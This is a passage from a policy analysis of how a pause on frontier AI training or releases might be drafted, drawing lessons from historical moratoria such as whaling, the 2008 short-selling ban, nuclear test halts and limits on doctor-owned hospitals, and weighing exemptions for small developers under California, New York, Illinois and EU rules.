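The International Whaling Commission's scientists finished part of their work on time, having assessed some stocks by 1990, including the minke whales of the Southern Hemisphere. In 1992 the members reached a compromise that seemed to bring hunting closer, possibly from April 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992). The scientists had also devised a cautious formula for setting quotas. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the chairman of its scientific committee resigned. The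 members accepted the formula in principle a year later but never agreed on how to inspect the hunts, so they never used it. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998) shows that the zero limits continued by default, with members changing only the dates in the tables because nobody had modified the limits.

Many governments and their voters had come to think that people should not kill whales for profit at all, even from a healthy stock, so more science could not have settled the disagreement. They see the moratorium's length as a success, and several species have recovered during it. Whaling countries had accepted a pause to count whales, and in their view the other side changed the purpose of the pause halfway through.

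Some moratoria let members opt out. A member of the International Whaling Commission is not bound by a new rule if it objects in time, and the commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* lists objections to the commercial whaling moratorium from Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Peru and Japan withdrew theirs, but Norway and Russia did not. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and hunts whales in its own waters.

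An international AI pause would face the same problem with opt-outs, since the countries most eager to build advanced models are the most likely to opt out. It would also have much less time to deal with the problem. A whale species can recover even if a few hundred are killed each year under an objection, but one country that kept training models could overtake all the others. Whales also recover simply because people leave them alone, whereas a withheld model is just as dangerous a year later unless somebody has improved its safeguards or the defences against it.

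### Short-selling in 2008

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back more cheaply before returning them. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, blamed "unbridled short selling" for sudden falls in other financial shares. On 18 September the SEC (2008) immediately banned short selling of shares in 799 institutions. The order was to last ten business days, and the SEC could by law extend it to at most 30 calendar days.

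On 2 October the SEC extended the order after finding that the emergency continued. The ban would end three business days after the president signed the bank rescue bill, or on 17 October, whichever came first. President Bush signed the bill the next day, so the ban ended on 8 October, after 14 trading days.

A signature is an excellent exit condition by Finke's criterion of verifiability but a poor one by the criterion of accuracy. Nobody could dispute that Bush had signed, but that did not show that the markets were calm. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 18 per cent in the week the ban ended. The condition still makes sense, because the regulator was treating the ban as a stopgap until a stronger measure arrived.

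Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013), in *Shackling Short Sellers*, measured the ban's effects from August to October 2008 by comparing banned shares with unbanned ones on the same exchange, matched in pairs by company size and trading volume. Some short-selling continued because market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time, were exempt. Among the largest quarter of the banned companies, short-selling fell from 28.2 to 6.6 per cent of trading.

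The ban made trading more expensive. The effective spread estimates the cost of buying a share and selling it again, as a percentage of its price. It rose from 2.78 to 4.26 per cent for shares on the original ban list, and from 2.56 to 3.62 per cent for the unbanned shares paired with them. The crisis raised costs everywhere, so the ban's contribution is roughly the difference between the two increases, 1.48 − 1.06 = 0.42 percentage points. Boehmer and colleagues estimated it at 0.35 points after including later additions to the list and making other adjustments. There was no clear change for the smallest companies. For the largest quarter of companies, the spread was 0.76 per cent during the ban and 0.29 per cent outside it, compared with 0.30 and 0.23 per cent for their unbanned pairs.

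The ban was supposed to support share prices, but the evidence suggests it did not. The government announced its bank rescue at about the same time, which makes any effect on bank shares hard to isolate, so Boehmer and colleagues looked at companies added to the list later, when the rescue news mattered less. Those companies' shares did not jump when the ban was extended to them, and they underperformed while it lasted.

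In *Short-Selling Bans around the World*, Beber and Pagano (2011) studied 16,491 shares in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Countries started and ended their bans on different dates, and some had none, which helps to separate a ban's effect from that of one country's rescue package. In their simplest comparison, quoted spreads were 1.98 percentage points wider under a full ban. The estimate falls to 0.46 points when they include only countries that banned short-selling in financial shares alone and control for each day's worldwide turmoil. The smaller estimate is more believable, and it is still large compared with the whole sample's median spread of 1.24 per cent.

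Prices also absorbed news, especially bad news, more slowly under a ban. Beber and Pagano found no evidence that bans supported prices anywhere except possibly in the United States, where the rescue may explain the effect. In their international data, small companies suffered most, but in the American data of Boehmer and colleagues they hardly suffered at all. Boehmer and colleagues attribute this difference to method, since Japan and South Korea, where long bans covered every share, account for 62 per cent of the days under a ban in the international study, and the United States for only 1 per cent.

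The most useful finding for a drafter is that spreads narrowed under a milder rule, which required short sellers to disclose their positions. They narrowed by 0.65 points in the simplest comparison and 0.50 in the stricter one. Beber and Pagano suggest that short sellers trade less aggressively when others can see their positions. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, told Reuters on 31 December 2008 that the agency would not impose the ban again because the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits.

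The list of protected companies grew even in those 14 days. The SEC let the stock exchanges decide which companies belonged on it, and they added many that the SEC had overlooked, along with industrial groups with large lending businesses, such as General Motors and General Electric. Eight companies asked to be removed. Some of these earned money from short-selling, and Boehmer and colleagues suspect they feared looking like hypocrites.

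The short-selling ban is very close in legal form to the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, with an agency acting overnight for a limited number of days. An AI pause would be much harder to judge afterwards, because its main benefit would be a disaster that did not happen. Boehmer and colleagues also had hundreds of unbanned shares to compare and prices for every trade, and a halt on all frontier models would offer neither.

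### New York's cryptocurrency limit, 2022 to 2024

In proof-of-work mining, computers compete to record Bitcoin transactions, which uses a great deal of electricity. Some companies had moved into old fossil-fuel power plants in New York and used the power on site. New York State Assembly's *NY A07389* (2021), a bill with 50 sponsors, all Democrats, became law on 22 November 2022. It barred the state from issuing new or renewed air permits to such plants for two years. Existing operations could continue at their current power use, and mines that ran on renewable energy were unaffected, according to Forkast.

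The law also required the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to produce a study. Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) lists what the study had to cover, including the sources and amount of the mines' electricity, greenhouse gases, other pollutants and water. The study was due after one year, which would have left legislators another year to act on it.

They never got that year. NYS DEC (2024) published the study's final scope, the list of questions it would answer, in April 2024, almost five months after the study itself was due. Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) complained that there was still no study with a month of the moratorium left. The moratorium expired anyway on 22 November 2024. A draft was available by August 2025, when Arnold & Porter described it.

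A 2025 bill in the New York State Senate would replace the moratorium's two-year limit with an end date one year after the study is finished. This would guarantee legislators time to read the study, but it would also let the department prolong the moratorium by never finishing it, which is roughly what has happened in Switzerland. The sponsors could add a final date to keep the moratorium from continuing indefinitely, and fund the study and set a deadline for each stage so that legislators have it before the moratorium ends.

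An AI pause risks giving a hard technical study and a short deadline to an agency with other duties. When the moratorium on cryptocurrency mining lapsed, a few more months of mining caused some extra pollution, but the state could still refuse permits later. If a lapse let a developer publish a dangerous model's weights, a later refusal could not undo the release. Mining companies could also move to a plant in another state during the moratorium, whereas a national pause on releases would leave American developers nowhere in the country to sell.

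### Dates, studies and defenders

| Moratorium | Planned length | Actual length | Did a date alone end it? | Was the required work on time? | Did those who gained defend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Until hazards were understood or containable | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to the official rules | No | Meeting yes, hazard tests no | Nobody had an obvious commercial gain |
| Swiss crops | 5 years | 25 years by the end of 2030 | No, parliament extended it five times | Research yes, draft law no | Yes |
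| Whaling | Open, with a review by 1990 | 40 years so far | No date | In part | Yes, if opponents of whaling count |
| Short-selling | 10 business days | 14 trading days | No, a signature came before the final date | None required | Little time to do so |
| New York mining | 2 years | 2 years | Yes | No | Yes, but too late |

Only New York's moratorium ended simply because its end date arrived. Switzerland's also had an end date, and in both places the promised work was unfinished when the date came. The Swiss had a large majority ready to vote for more time, while New York's legislators passed no extension before the deadline. An end date forces supporters of a moratorium to find the votes for an extension, but it doesn't stop a majority from extending it. The 30-day limit on the short-selling ban was stronger, because the agency that wanted the ban had no power to lift the limit. The cap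 on the secretary's extensions in the 180-day example would work the same way.

In all four cases that required work during the pause, the work was late or incomplete. It came closest to schedule at Asilomar, where the organisers were waiting to resume their own experiments. New York's department lost nothing by being late, and the Swiss government gained time. This is an argument for giving the work to people who lose from delay, such as the developers, although they also have the strongest reason to conclude that their products are safe. Paying independent testers to meet a deadline would be a reasonable compromise.

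Research may have no effect on a moratorium even when it is finished on time. The Swiss research programme reported before the ban was due to expire, and the whaling scientists produced a usable formula, but no text specified what had to happen if the results were reassuring. A drafter who wants evidence to affect the decision should specify in advance which findings would end the pause and which would extend it.

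Moratoria gained defenders wherever they lasted long enough for people to build a business or a cause around them. A release pause could gain some quickly. The company with the best model on sale when the pause began would keep its lead while its rivals could not release newer models, and sellers of cheaper models would have longer to catch up. But these companies would also be paying for models they could not release, so it is hard to say which way each would lobby. The short-selling ban suggests that a list of protected companies, at least, will attract additions within days.

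### Why famous cases mislead

These five are well known partly because their endings were unusual, so the table is not a guide to how likely each ending is. Long moratoria are also overrepresented among those in force at any given time. Suppose that legislatures start ten moratoria every year, nine that last one year and one that lasts 20. After two decades, 29 are in force at any time, nine short and 20 long. The long ones are a tenth of all those started but more than two-thirds of those in force. People who warn that temporary bans become permanent tend to draw their examples from the moratoria in force.

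The opposite bias exists too, because scientists like to retell the story of recombinant DNA, in which everyone complied and the fears proved exaggerated, while few people wrote histories of voluntary halts that collapsed in a week. Five cases are also too few to separate the effect of a moratorium's wording from the effect of its circumstances. The Swiss ban might have lasted just as long without an end date, since it was popular, and the biologists might have resumed work in 1975 under almost any text.

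Other famous halts would have the same problem. The 2010 drilling moratorium ended seven weeks early and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research took 38 months, but people also remember these because something dramatic came before them. A fairer sample would include every moratorium that a set of legislatures passed over a decade. American towns, for instance, often stop issuing certain building permits for six months or a year while they rewrite their zoning rules. Counting how many of those halts ended on time would give a much better base rate, although frontier AI differs from housing in nearly every way that matters here.

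## Rushes before a pause and rebounds after it

The length of a moratorium does not measure how much activity moved to the weeks before or after it. If developers rush models out before a pause or hold them until it ends, the pause may change the date of a dangerous release without making the release safer.

Suppose Congress announces in January that the 180-day release pause will run from 1 March to 28 August 2027, and a company expects to finish testing a new model on 1 April. Launching at the end of February would normally gain the company one extra month of sales. With the pause coming, it would gain six months, during which no rival could launch anything newer. The easiest way to save a month is to cut testing, so announcing the start date in advance gives companies with nearly finished models the strongest incentive to rush.

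A known end date gives companies a reason to prepare for it. A company that knows it can sell again on 28 August can finish its models, sign up customers and set aside computing power for that day. Its rivals will do the same, so models that would have come out one by one over six months may all come out in a week.

### Doctors' hospitals, 2003 and 2010

American limits on doctor-owned hospitals are a good test of whether builders rush before a pause, because Congress gave them no notice in 2003 and nine months' notice in 2010. CHRT's *Physician Ownership in Hospitals and Outpatient Facilities* (2013) explains that federal law generally stops doctors from referring patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65, to places the doctors own. An exception allowed such referrals if the doctor had a stake in the whole hospital. Groups of doctors used this to open small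 hospitals for profitable heart, bone and surgical work, and ordinary hospitals lobbied for a halt.

President Bush signed an 18-month moratorium on 8 December 2003, and it took effect that day. According to guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2004), it exempted hospitals that were already open or "under development" on 18 November, almost three weeks earlier, so nobody could qualify by starting work after the signing. Officials judged whether a project was under development by its building plans, funding, zoning and state approvals, along with any other evidence. One applicant, which had an option on land and some of the drawings, told American Medical News (2004) that it thought it met only one of the four criteria.

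Officials were slow to decide such cases. According to *Specialty Hospitals* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, 40 hospitals had applied for the exemption by the end of April 2005. With six weeks of the moratorium left, officials had approved 12 and refused two, one had withdrawn, and 25 were still waiting for an answer.

MedPAC (2005), which advises Congress on Medicare, concluded that the moratorium "effectively halted" new development. The yearly counts in the American Hospital Association's *Physician Ownership and Self-referral in Hospitals* still rose, by 27 in 2003, 21 in 2004, 16 in 2005 and 12 in 2006, which is consistent with MedPAC's conclusion because exempt projects continued to open. The figures show no rush after the cut-off, but they are too coarse to rule one out in the months before it.

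The evidence of a rebound is weaker. When the moratorium expired in June 2005, CMS refused to enrol new specialty hospitals, and Congress extended this refusal until August 2006, according to American Medical News (2006). In 2007 the American Hospital Association counted 177 of these hospitals and another 85 in development. But the association had lobbied for the moratorium, and when GAO checked an earlier list of 52 projects from the association and others, 21 appeared not to be doctor-owned specialty hospitals. Representatives of the specialty hospitals had told GAO that uncertainty about further federal action would keep growth gradual. Fear of another pause can therefore dampen a rebound, at least when the investment takes years to pay off.

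The Affordable Care Act, signed on 23 March 2010, gave new physician-owned hospitals until 31 December to open and get certified for Medicare. KFF Health News' *Physician-Owned Hospitals Racing To Meet Health Law Deadline* describes construction crews in York, Pennsylvania, working 21 hours a day. A trade group expected as many as 30 hospitals to make the deadline and 44 to miss it.

Elizabeth Plummer and William Wempe of Texas Christian University measured the rush in Texas, which has about 40 per cent of the country's doctor-owned hospitals. HealthExec's *Study* reports that 64 opened there from 2004 to 2009, or about 11 a year. Another 20 opened in 2010, but only nine opened in the next three years. Only four new hospitals in 2010 had other kinds of owner, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Physician-owned hospitals increased just before feds put in limits*, so a general building boom does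 not explain the jump.

At the earlier rate, Texas would have gained about 32 doctor-owned hospitals from 2011 to 2013, so the ban prevented roughly 23. The nine or so extra openings in 2010 offset about 40 per cent of that. At the same rate, a six-month halt would have prevented only five or six openings, fewer than the nine or so that the rush brought forward. Builders would have had less reason to hurry for a six-month halt, and the earlier rate may be too low because it includes the years of the first moratorium. But a short pause with long notice could plausibly bring forward more releases than it prevents. The law professor David Hyman, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Obamacare wounds doctor-owned hospitals*, thought the owners who "rushed to get in under the deadline" would otherwise have filed six or nine months later.

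The same law gave existing hospitals no notice of its limits on expansion, which took effect on the day it was signed. This left the future of a $35 million project in Tyler, Texas, uncertain and led its owners to sue. *Physician Self-Referral* (2015) also mentions confusion among hospitals under construction at the time. Owners who could not expand used their existing facilities more heavily, and surgeries per operating room rose by 16.3 per cent. An AI company in the same position could let its existing models reason for longer on each problem.

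### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1962

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. These are the Arms Control Association's counts of their tests.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 |
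| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 |

A rush of tests preceded this moratorium too. As a halt became likely in late 1957, American weapons laboratories sought approval for an unprecedented number of tests, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II*. The Defense Nuclear Agency's *Operation HARDTACK II* lists 19 weapons tests and 18 safety experiments in Nevada in the seven weeks from 12 September to 30 October 1958, almost half of the year's total. On 31 October one last device hung from a balloon, ready to fire, but crews lowered and disarmed it shortly after midnight. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes the burst partly to the moratorium and partly to the arms race, which was speeding up anyway.

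The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out 59 tests in four months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It had clearly prepared for them. In *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), written a week after the first test, the CIA dated the decision to late July but thought work at the test sites had been under way for many months. In *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of government records, an official named Scoville dates the logistics to spring 1961 and says design work had "obviously" continued since 1958.

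The United States had prepared less, which allows a rough comparison. It resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union but carried out only ten tests that year, all underground according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. It did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. The gap of 49 tests is a generous estimate of what preparation gave the Soviet Union in 1961, because some of the gap was due to President Kennedy's choice to test only underground at first and some to Soviet motives. The CIA thought that Soviet leaders wanted to intimidate the West over Berlin and that their military urgently wanted tests related to missile defence.

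Secret preparation explains much less of the testing in 1962, when the United States was less prepared than the Soviet Union but carried out more tests. By then both governments had been preparing openly for months. Nuclear Weapon Archive adds that a permanent ban on atmospheric tests seemed imminent, so some of the American tests that year were rushed through before the next halt.

Whether the moratorium reduced testing overall depends on the year chosen for comparison. The Soviet Union carried out 138 tests from 1959 to 1962. At its 1958 rate it would have carried out 136, so by that measure it made up for every test it had missed, but at its 1957 rate it would have carried out only 64. The United States carried out 106 tests in those four years, compared with 128 at its 1957 rate and 308 at its rate in the rush of 1958.

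By 1961 the nuclear test moratorium had no fixed end, which helped the side that intended to break it, because only that side knew when to be ready. A published end date removes this advantage but lets everyone prepare for the same day. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, worried that even a treaty banning tests would not prevent preparations for another series. A pause on AI releases would not prevent preparations either, since companies could still do everything except sell their new models.

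### Several generations at once

If four companies each finish a new generation of models every two months during a release pause, each will have three ready after six months, or 12 in total. Each company would probably launch only its best. Users would then have roughly the models they would have had without the pause, but no experience with the ones in between.

That experience gives people who defend computer networks some idea of what the next model will do. Criminals would lose the practice too, though they need to find only one weakness. Months of extra use inside the company may also expose faults in a held-back model that a hurried launch would have missed. The jump is most worrying if the company has spent those months building the next model instead of examining the finished one.

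### A larger jump after a training pause

A pause on training stops the intermediate models from being built, but chips keep arriving and researchers keep finding better methods. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run grows fivefold each year, and better methods make each operation three times as useful each year. After a pause of t years, the first new run is then equivalent to one with 5ᵗ × 3ᵗ = 15ᵗ times the compute of the last run before the pause. That is about 3.9 times after six months and 15 times after twelve.

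The calculation assumes that chip deliveries continue at the usual pace and that a company can put all its new chips into one run. It also assumes that researchers improve their methods as quickly as before, even though they cannot test them at full scale. The fivefold figure is the top of Epoch AI's range for the largest training runs. Those runs have grown partly because companies ran them for longer and used more of their chips, so a company's stock of chips may grow more slowly.

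The pause does not put companies ahead, because they would have reached 15 times the compute after a year anyway. Without the pause, though, they would have built several models along the way that testers could have examined. Companies cannot save idle chip time for later, because a chip left unused in May cannot do twice as much work in August. But they can store some of the chips' work by using them to generate training data during the pause.

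The AI Futures Project calls computing power that companies cannot use for better models "dry tinder", because it could lead to a very fast burst of progress once an agreement collapses. The group worries about this mainly for international agreements, which could last for years, and less for a pause in one country.

The main objection to the calculation is that investors would buy fewer chips during a pause. Companies build data centres because they expect better models to bring in more money, so pausing better models should reduce that spending. This table shows how much the result depends on that reduction.

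| Yearly growth during the pause | Jump after six months | Jump after twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 5x, methods 3x | 3.9x | 15x |
| Compute 2x, methods 3x | 2.4x | 6x |
| No new compute, methods 3x | 1.7x | 3x |
| Compute 2x, methods 2x | 2x | 4x |

The objection is weak for a six-month pause with a firm end date. Companies order chips and start buildings long before they use them, and those that cancelled would be behind when training resumed. Some might even spend more to be first. The objection is much stronger for a pause that lasts a year or has no end date, so the 15-fold figure is less reliable than the 3.9-fold one. Even without new chips, a year of improvements in methods would still permit a threefold jump.

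### Starting without a rush

A pause that takes effect immediately gives companies no time to rush out releases beforehand. An agency can impose one overnight, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, but this strands customers and interrupts unfinished work. Congress debates in public, so even a law that takes effect on signing leaves companies months to launch models.

The 2003 moratorium dealt with this by setting a cut-off date before the signing. A bill introduced on 10 January could likewise cover every model not on general sale that day. A company could still launch a model in February, but it would have to withdraw it if the bill passed. The cut-off deters a rush only if companies think the bill will pass, and a withdrawal would harm customers who had started to rely on the model in good faith.

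An early cut-off suits releases better than training, because anyone can check whether a model was on sale, but whether a project was under way is often disputed. The 2010 law barred new investment by doctors after 23 March, which led to a dispute over Cypress Pointe, a hospital in Louisiana. A finance company owned the vacant building on that date, but the doctors who later invested argued that they were continuing a five-year-old project. The drafter of an AI pause could exempt only training runs that the developer had registered with the government before the cut-off.

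If Congress has to give notice of a pause, it can at least require models launched before the pause starts to pass a safety test. The hospitals that opened in 2010 had to be both built and certified by the deadline, so builders could not skip inspection.

### Reopening in stages

Staged access spreads out the arrival of new models. A company might open a held-back model first to independent testers and people who defend important networks, then to business customers, and a month or two later to everyone, with downloadable weights last. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 returned or launched this way in the summer of 2026. The drawback is that somebody chooses which customers go first, and those customers gain an advantage over their competitors. Staged access also doesn't reduce the size of the jump after a training pause, since the new model already exists by the time anyone gets access.

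A testing queue can prevent a flood of releases, but it can easily prolong the pause. If testers can examine two models a month, testing the 12 held-back models would take six months. If each company may submit only one model at a time and chooses its best, the first round would take two months. Serving companies in order of application would start a new rush to submit, so a lottery among everyone who applies in the first week would be better. The 25 hospitals still waiting in April 2005 show that the government must hire the testers before the queue forms.

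To control the jump after a training pause, regulators can limit the size of training runs and raise the limit in steps. The limit has to account for better methods as well as more chips. After a twelve-month pause, better methods would make a run the size of the largest one before the pause equivalent to a run with three times as much compute. Suppose regulators allow a run of that size on the first day and then let the equivalent compute triple every three months, which gives testers some time to examine each new model. Measured in actual operations and compared with the largest run before the pause, the limits would be as follows.

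| Months after the pause ends | Largest run allowed | Largest run a company could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 5x |
| 3 | 2.3x | 7.5x |
| 6 | 5.2x | 11x |
| 9 | 12x | 17x |
| 12 | 27x | 25x |

The limit stops constraining companies only after a year, because they keep getting more chips and better methods while it rises. If a training run takes more than three months, the increases would have to be larger or further apart.

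After a full pause, the AI Futures Project would bring in its milder scheme, which allots perhaps 70 per cent of computing power to outside customers, 25 per cent to published safety research and 5 per cent to making models more capable. Even if these shares stay fixed, the computing power available for making models more capable grows as companies add chips. If a company's computing power grows fivefold during a one-year pause, 5 per cent of it equals a quarter of what the company had when the pause began. The group would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares, and the government would probably need to do so before the pause ends.

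Rising limits are far easier to combine with a short pause. With the same growth figures and threefold steps, companies would return to their ordinary path three months after the end of a six-month pause, but twelve months after the end of a twelve-month pause. The longer pause would hold American companies back for two years in total, well beyond most estimates of their lead over China.

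## Exempting small developers: burden against risk

The reasons for sparing small AI developers paperwork are much weaker when a rule only requires them to wait. American state laws on frontier AI, which call for reports and audits, already spare small developers the most expensive duties. Drafters are often tempted to leave small developers out of a pause as well, because a slowdown that a large company can withstand might put a small one out of business.

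### Why small firms often get lighter rules

Some costs of obeying a rule are the same for firms of every size, such as finding out what it requires, paying for advice and setting up records. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, modelled regulation as a tax on harm, with administrative costs for both firms and the agency. They found that when compliance costs larger firms less relative to their size, lighter rules for smaller firms can sometimes make some people better off and nobody worse off.

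*Does Size Matter?* (2004), by the law professor Steven Bradford, gives a test for when to exempt a firm from a rule. Let F be the fixed cost of complying, a the additional cost per dollar of the firm's size S, and b the harm that the rule prevents per dollar of size. Exempting the firm makes sense if F + aS is greater than bS. When b is greater than a, this means that S is less than F ÷ (b − a).

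Suppose a yearly safety audit costs every developer $3 million plus 1 per cent of its revenue, and prevents harm equal to 4 per cent of its revenue. The audit prevents more harm than it costs once revenue exceeds $100 million ($3 million ÷ 0.03), so the exemption should stop there. A developer with revenue of $50 million would spend $3.5 million to prevent $2 million of harm, while one with revenue of $500 million would spend $8 million to prevent $20 million.

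The evidence mostly supports the premise that regulation costs small firms proportionally more. Bradford cites an estimate that American firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, 60 per cent more than larger firms. Brock and Evans's 1986 study of pollution controls found no substantial advantage for large firms, but small firms already had exemptions, which may explain the result.

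Exemptions also require officials to check who qualifies, and firms may stay small or reorganise to remain exempt. Bradford concludes that these drawbacks justify a lower size limit for exemptions, and that for some rules they outweigh the benefits of exempting anyone.

### What a pause costs a small company

A pause on releases requires very little paperwork. If the fixed cost falls from $3 million to $100,000 for legal advice and the percentages stay the same, the exemption should stop at about $3.3 million of revenue instead of $100 million. Bradford finds no general case for an exemption when there are no fixed costs. He considers that situation too rare to matter much, but a pause comes close to it.

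The main cost of a pause is lost sales, which depend less on a company's size than on whether it already has something to sell. A start-up with $60 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month can last a year. If it finishes its first model on the day a six-month pause begins, it will use up half its money while it waits. An established developer, or a small company with a product already on the market, can keep selling during the pause.

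The start-up might go bankrupt, but Bradford argues that this alone doesn't justify an exemption. If applying a rule to a firm prevents more harm than it causes, counting the loss of whatever the firm would have produced, the firm should comply or close. That is harsh when the harm is only a forecast. A government that wanted to keep the start-up in business could lend it $30 million to cover the six months without allowing its model to go on sale.

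### When a small company has a dangerous model

Bradford's test assumes that regulating a large firm prevents more harm than regulating a small one. This is true of factory smoke, which increases with output. It is less true of AI, because a single model can do great damage even if a small firm built it.

Suppose that releasing a certain model would cause expected harm of $200 million whoever made it, and that a pause costs any company 2 per cent of its yearly revenue. Pausing a company with revenue of $1 billion would cost $20 million, a tenth of the harm prevented. Pausing one with revenue of $50 billion would cost $1 billion, five times the harm prevented. On these figures, the larger company should get the exemption. The example overstates the case for this, because a larger company's online service reaches more people, including more criminals. But if both companies publish their weights,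 anyone can download either model, and the size of the company hardly affects the harm.

Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, argues that exempt firms may cause more than their share of harm because they take fewer precautions and because the exemption draws harmful activity towards them. This shift could happen quickly during an AI pause. Engineers could leave a paused company for an exempt one, investors could follow, and customers who wanted the newest model would have to buy it from an exempt company.

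Kaplow also shows that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a larger exemption. A rule can be worthwhile without making each unit of output safer, because it leads firms to produce less of something harmful. A release pause works largely this way. In Kaplow's model, a firm that shrinks to qualify for an exemption produces less, but each remaining unit does more harm, so total harm can rise or fall. The drop in output is less reassuring for AI, because a company can give its model away and have no revenue at all.

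Lawsuits are a poor substitute for the pause. A start-up with $60 million could not pay for $1 billion of damage, so liability beyond what it owns gives it little extra reason to be careful. Kaplow notes the irony that economists often justify regulation on the grounds that lawsuits don't deter such firms well, and governments then exempt the same firms.

The risk of exempting small developers depends on what they can build. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million. A single run can therefore be cheap, but that figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, and DeepSeek had a wealthy hedge fund behind it, so it doesn't show that a small company could have done the whole project.

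Adapting somebody else's model takes far less money. In January 2025 a Stanford-led team fine-tuned an open-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 worked examples that a Google model had helped to produce. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. However, the team depended on two large companies for the base model and the examples, and skill at mathematics does not show that a model can help make weapons.

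OpenAI tested for dangerous skills more directly before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, and it still did worse than o3, which OpenAI offered only as a service. The result is mildly reassuring about firms that adapt downloadable models, although OpenAI was testing its own product and better starting models have appeared since.

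These cases suggest that small developers rarely build the most advanced models but can catch up cheaply. An exemption is therefore least dangerous at the start of a pause. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight developers are about four months behind the frontier. If that is right and they keep their usual speed, they could surpass the models already on sale before a six-month pause ends.

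### What the laws ask of smaller developers

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model by its training compute and then divide developers by revenue. A small developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still has duties, but fewer than a large developer.

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and regularly send the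 state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

California's legislators acknowledged this compromise in the act's findings. They wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that another law might then be needed.

New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, but the amended act uses California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under the amended act, large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and help to pay for the office that oversees them, while developers of every size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours,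 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version leaves out distilled models.

Illinois added the most expensive duty, an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first American law to require such audits of large AI developers, again those with revenue above $500 million. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Bradford's argument fits this kind of duty best, because much of an audit's cost does not depend on how much the developer sells.

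The EU AI Act sets duties mainly according to the model rather than the developer's size. A small company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" has the same core duties as a large one, including testing the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. The Act gives smaller firms simpler ways to comply and, for many violations, lower maximum fines, but as adopted in 2024 it does not apply those lower maximums to fines on makers of general-purpose models. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

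| Law | What decides the heavier duties | What a smaller frontier developer must still do | Special exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million | Short public report; incident reports within 15 days | None for universities |
| New York RAISE Act | Revenue above $500 million | Short public report; incident reports within 72 hours | Academic research at New York universities; Empire AI, a state research consortium |
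| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million, for the yearly audit | Duties much like those in California and New York | No audit for smaller developers |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk of the model | The same core duties, with simpler ways to comply | Some documentation for open-source models without systemic risk |

None of these laws is a precedent for exempting small developers from a pause. The American laws reduce what small developers must document and report, while the European law keeps the duties most directly related to danger. A pause modelled on either could give small developers shorter forms and quicker answers but still hold back their dangerous models like everyone else's.

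### Revenue, spending, compute or staff

Bradford advises measuring size by whatever grows with the benefit of the rule. For a minimum wage that is hours worked, and for pollution it is the amount discharged. For an AI pause it would be the danger of the models a company can release. A company's accounts don't show this, so a drafter has to use a proxy. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them.

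| Measure of size | When the developer knows it | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's revenue | Once the year is over | Yes, if the company publishes accounts | Misses a rich company that sells nothing |
| Yearly AI research spending | Roughly, from its budget | Partly, because somebody must decide what counts as AI research | Can catch a large company that builds no frontier models |
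| Cost of training one model | Roughly, before the run | Only with access to bills and contracts | Leaves out earlier research, and falls as chips get cheaper |
| Yearly compute for training | Roughly, before the year begins | With data-centre records | Misses skill copied from another model |
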